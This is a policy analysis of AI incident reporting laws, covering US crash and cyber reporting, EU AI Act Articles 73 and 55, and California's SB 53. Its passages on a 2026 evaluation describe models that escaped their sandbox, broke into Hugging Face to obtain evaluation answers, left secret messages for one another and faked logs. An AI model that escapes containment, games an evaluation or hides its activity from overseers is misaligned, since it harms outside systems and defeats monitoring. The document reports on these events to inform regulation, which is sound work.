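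The main objection is that companies may not report. The hospital and railroad schemes described earlier offered confidentiality and still struggled to attract reports. McGregor hoped companies and governments would share incident data alongside his database, but after eight years this has mostly not happened. Even if NIST kept reports confidential, the liability problem might remain, since a company's internal records could still come out in a lawsuit. Many companies instead keep bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

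The short list of required answers makes reporting easier but risks leaving permanent gaps in the record. The hub would be most useful for information that a mandate on companies tends to miss, such as warnings from employees. Croxton and colleagues want the law to protect those employees from retaliation. The hub is a weak substitute for requiring developers to disclose their own serious failures.

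Congress has considered several bills on the subject. H.R. 9333, the latest that McGregor describes, appeared in June 2026. It would define terms such as "hazard", "failure" and "safety incident", begin with voluntary measures, and create a path to federal incident reporting.

### Two American precedents

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA used its existing power to demand information from companies, so it did not have to write a new regulation first. It amended the order that August and again in 2023 and 2025. The 2025 version gave companies more time to report serious crashes and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones.

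The order quickly produced data. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 522 crashes over about ten months, 392 involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. The agency had investigated only about 40 such crashes over the previous several years, though an investigation by its specialists is far more thorough than a company's report. The reports were also a poor basis for comparing manufacturers. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, partly because its cars transmit crash data automatically, while other companies often learned of crashes only from customers.

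Even so, NHTSA learned of hundreds of crashes while it was still adjusting the rules. It could start quickly because a crash is easy to recognize and a car can record whether the system was on. Few AI harms have such a clear trigger for reporting. An unauthorized break-in by an AI agent might have one, but psychological harm from a chatbot would not.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) delays mandatory reporting until after the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has issued a detailed rule. Congress passed the law after major attacks such as SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline had raised doubts about relying on voluntary reports, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). When the duty begins, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial cyber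 incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

CIRCIA became law on March 15, 2022. It gave CISA two years to propose a reporting rule and 18 months after publishing the proposal to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published the proposal in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported that CISA had moved its target to May 2026. CISA later moved it again, to September. According to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), the rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10. More than four and a half years after the law passed, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents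 to CISA.

A funding lapse at CISA's parent department postponed meetings with industry and caused some of the delay (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). Most of the disagreements were about the reporting duty itself. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) lists them: which companies the rule should cover, what should trigger a report, how quickly companies must file, what records they must keep, and how to align the rule with other reporting laws. Companies had a fair complaint about duplicate reports, but the attempt to settle everything in one rule left the government without any of the mandatory reports Congress wanted. Congress could have started by requiring a short list of large operators to report ransom payments, since a company knows when it has paid a ransom.

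CISA could improve its form without the final rule. On November 9, 2026, it released a more detailed version for voluntary reports, with questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used set of terms for describing what attackers do. The agency drew on years of feedback and could make the change by updating a web page, but deciding who must report still required a regulation.

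## What happened when the EU and US states legislated first

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California, New York and Illinois have since followed, and like the EU they did not wait for a common definition or form. The lack of a common form has caused few problems so far. Most problems have come from the criteria for when a company must report, which are vague in Europe and very narrow in the United States.

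### Two reporting duties in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, or as safety components in machinery. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

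- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several countries. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. That rule would help preserve the kind of evidence that was missing in the Tessa case.

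Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office. The office is the European Commission's AI regulator. This duty took effect on August 2, 2025, three months before the Commission published a reporting template. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

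### What the Act left undefined

The EU AI Act gave the European Commission until August 2, 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. The Commission published a draft that September. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote that many terms in the definition of a serious incident were vague or undefined and that companies had widely criticized them.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* fills in much of what the Act left undefined. The Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", so the draft gives examples, including misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. Under the draft, a psychological illness is serious if it keeps someone from significant life activities, and property damage should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price to count as serious. A disruption of infrastructure can count as irreversible if it destroys essential records that nobody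 can reconstruct.

The draft's most important choice is to limit which breaches of fundamental rights must be reported. The Act does not say that a breach must be serious, so a literal reader would report every one. The draft asks only for those that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. This is a sensible way to avoid flooding regulators with reports, but it is a big change to make in guidance that courts don't have to follow.

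Parts of the draft were unfinished. Several lists end in a blank, and a sentence on when a provider should contact product certification bodies stops after the word "if". The Commission also postponed explaining how Article 73 would fit with reporting duties under data protection and cybersecurity law. When the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed the Act's progress in summer 2026, the Commission had still not published a final version, and it does not seem to have done so since.

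### The AI Omnibus

European standards bodies were also late with the technical standards that companies would use to show they met the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that would delay those rules until standards and other support were available or a final deadline arrived. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products.

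The Omnibus is the closest lawmakers have come to deciding whether AI rules should wait for standards. They accepted a long delay but set its end date themselves instead of leaving it to the standards bodies. The history of CIRCIA, the American cyber reporting law, suggests they were right to set a date. However, the late standards cover matters such as risk management and data quality, so the Omnibus is weak evidence on whether a reporting form must come first.

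The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Omnibus postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Article 73, the incident reporting requirement, is in a later chapter, so it took effect with most of the Act on August 2, 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were postponed.

The most natural reading is that Article 73 is in force but doesn't yet require anyone to report. A regulator would struggle to penalize a company for failing to report an incident involving a high-risk system before the classification rules apply, even if it argued that the Act's annexes already list the relevant uses and products. Lawmakers could have avoided this uncertainty by giving Article 73 the same dates as the classification rules.

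### The first test of Article 55

A real incident tested Article 55 in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in an isolated computing environment and with their usual safety filters off. The models found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to OpenAI's evaluation.

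OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, even though the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, not for the models underneath them. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the company had not formally reported two other incidents. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, according to independent researchers, its agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv suggested that the company might be interpreting "serious" narrowly, which the Act's wording makes easy.

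It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were unsure how this applies when a supposedly contained test affects outside systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

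By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the Act's first enforcement test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. A clearer reporting trigger would have given the Commission much of this information without an investigation.

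### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. CalMatters (2025) describes it as applying only to companies with $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold limits some of the law's other duties, but the duty to report incidents covers every frontier developer. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
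- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

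The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The text of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, requires the reporting mechanism to include only four items:

- the date;
- the reasons the event qualifies;
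- a short description;
- whether the event involved internal use of the model.

Cal OES runs an online portal for developers and the public, and its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* states that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. Four items are enough to get reports started, but they don't include the model's name. The developer can amend the report later.

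On August 10, a Cal OES official told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the law's exclusion of safety evaluations as one reason.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought the answer was less certain. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not apply. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to prove. They also did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

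In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that provided evidence on that last point. They found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The findings make deception much more plausible, but they came more than two weeks after the state had given its answer. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law should not require a company to know such things before it reports, because finding them out is the purpose of reporting.

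SB 53 also exempts reports from the state's public records law, although Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary with anonymized, combined information. If nothing in 2026 met the test, the first summary will contain little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

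In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and writes that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a problem for people who want to start now and improve the rules from experience. In 2026 California learned about the escaped agents from company announcements, researchers and journalists, and learned very little through its reporting law.

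### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois's SB 315 share California's definition, so companies don't face three different tests, but all three states miss the same events. Agreeing on a definition therefore achieves little if the definition is too narrow.

New York differs mainly in its deadline, which is 72 hours instead of 15 days. *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, from Foxxe Labs, treats the shorter deadline as a challenge to the EU, although Article 73 already sets a two-day limit for the worst infrastructure failures. A shorter deadline also makes little difference if an event falls outside the definition of a reportable incident.

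### What companies want

Companies that operate in several sectors or countries worry about reporting the same event more than once. The AI Act partly addresses this concern. Where another EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty on a high-risk use, such as running a power grid, under Article 73 the provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights. But makers of machinery, lifts and toys may still have to report an incident twice. The European Commission asked companies for examples of such overlaps in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

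California instead lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are equivalent to the state's or stricter. Developers can then comply with state law by following the federal requirements, and would violate it by breaking them. However, the federal requirements need not include sending reports to California, so the state could lose direct access to the reports.

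OpenAI wants the states to adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". It opposed California's first AI safety bill and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it. After the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company wants the law to cover conduct that "could bypass" another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

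That trigger would be a clear improvement because it does not require an injury or proof of deception. It would still omit other mistakes by AI agents, such as filing false applications on a public website, and it would not cover stolen weights.

Critics doubted OpenAI's motives more than the proposal itself. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, welcomed the request but found the company's account of its past support "a little funny". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

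A national standard could also lock in the weaknesses of California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both papers can be right, provided Congress does not stop states from correcting the reporting trigger.

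### Two cases under four sets of rules

Suppose an AI hiring system used across a large company rejects qualified women because of their sex. In a second case, thieves copy the weights of a frontier model, but nobody is hurt.

| Rules | Hiring system rejects women | Stolen weights, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's proposal | Report as an incident | Unclear, probably a hazard and so voluntary |
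| EU Article 73 | Report, but probably only from December 2027 | No report |
| EU Article 55 | Usually no report | Report, for companies that follow the EU's code of practice |
| California's SB 53 | No report | No report |

The hiring case is an incident under CSET's definition because it violates the applicants' rights. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 also lists it as an example of a reportable breach, but the high-risk classification of hiring tools does not apply until December 2027. Article 55 would apply only if the tool ran on one of the most capable general-purpose models and that model had contributed to the discrimination. SB 53 does not cover the case because it involved no death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk.

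The theft is harder to classify under CSET's proposal. The developer has lost valuable property, but its AI system did not cause the loss. The stolen model is probably a hazard, which CSET would leave to voluntary reporting. If an AI agent had carried out the theft, the same loss would count as an incident.

Article 73 does not cover the theft either, because no high-risk system malfunctioned. For Article 55, the Commission points providers to its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps them show they comply. The code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights, and sets a five-day limit for a first report. A company that has not signed the code could argue that theft alone causes none of the harms listed in the Act. In California, New York and Illinois, the theft becomes reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. Arnold and Llerena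 want states to require reports of model theft even when no harm has followed.

The forms are much easier to reconcile than these results. California asks for four items and the EU also asks about corrective measures, so a company could probably satisfy both with one longer report. But California would receive no report of either case even if it adopted CSET's entire list of fields.
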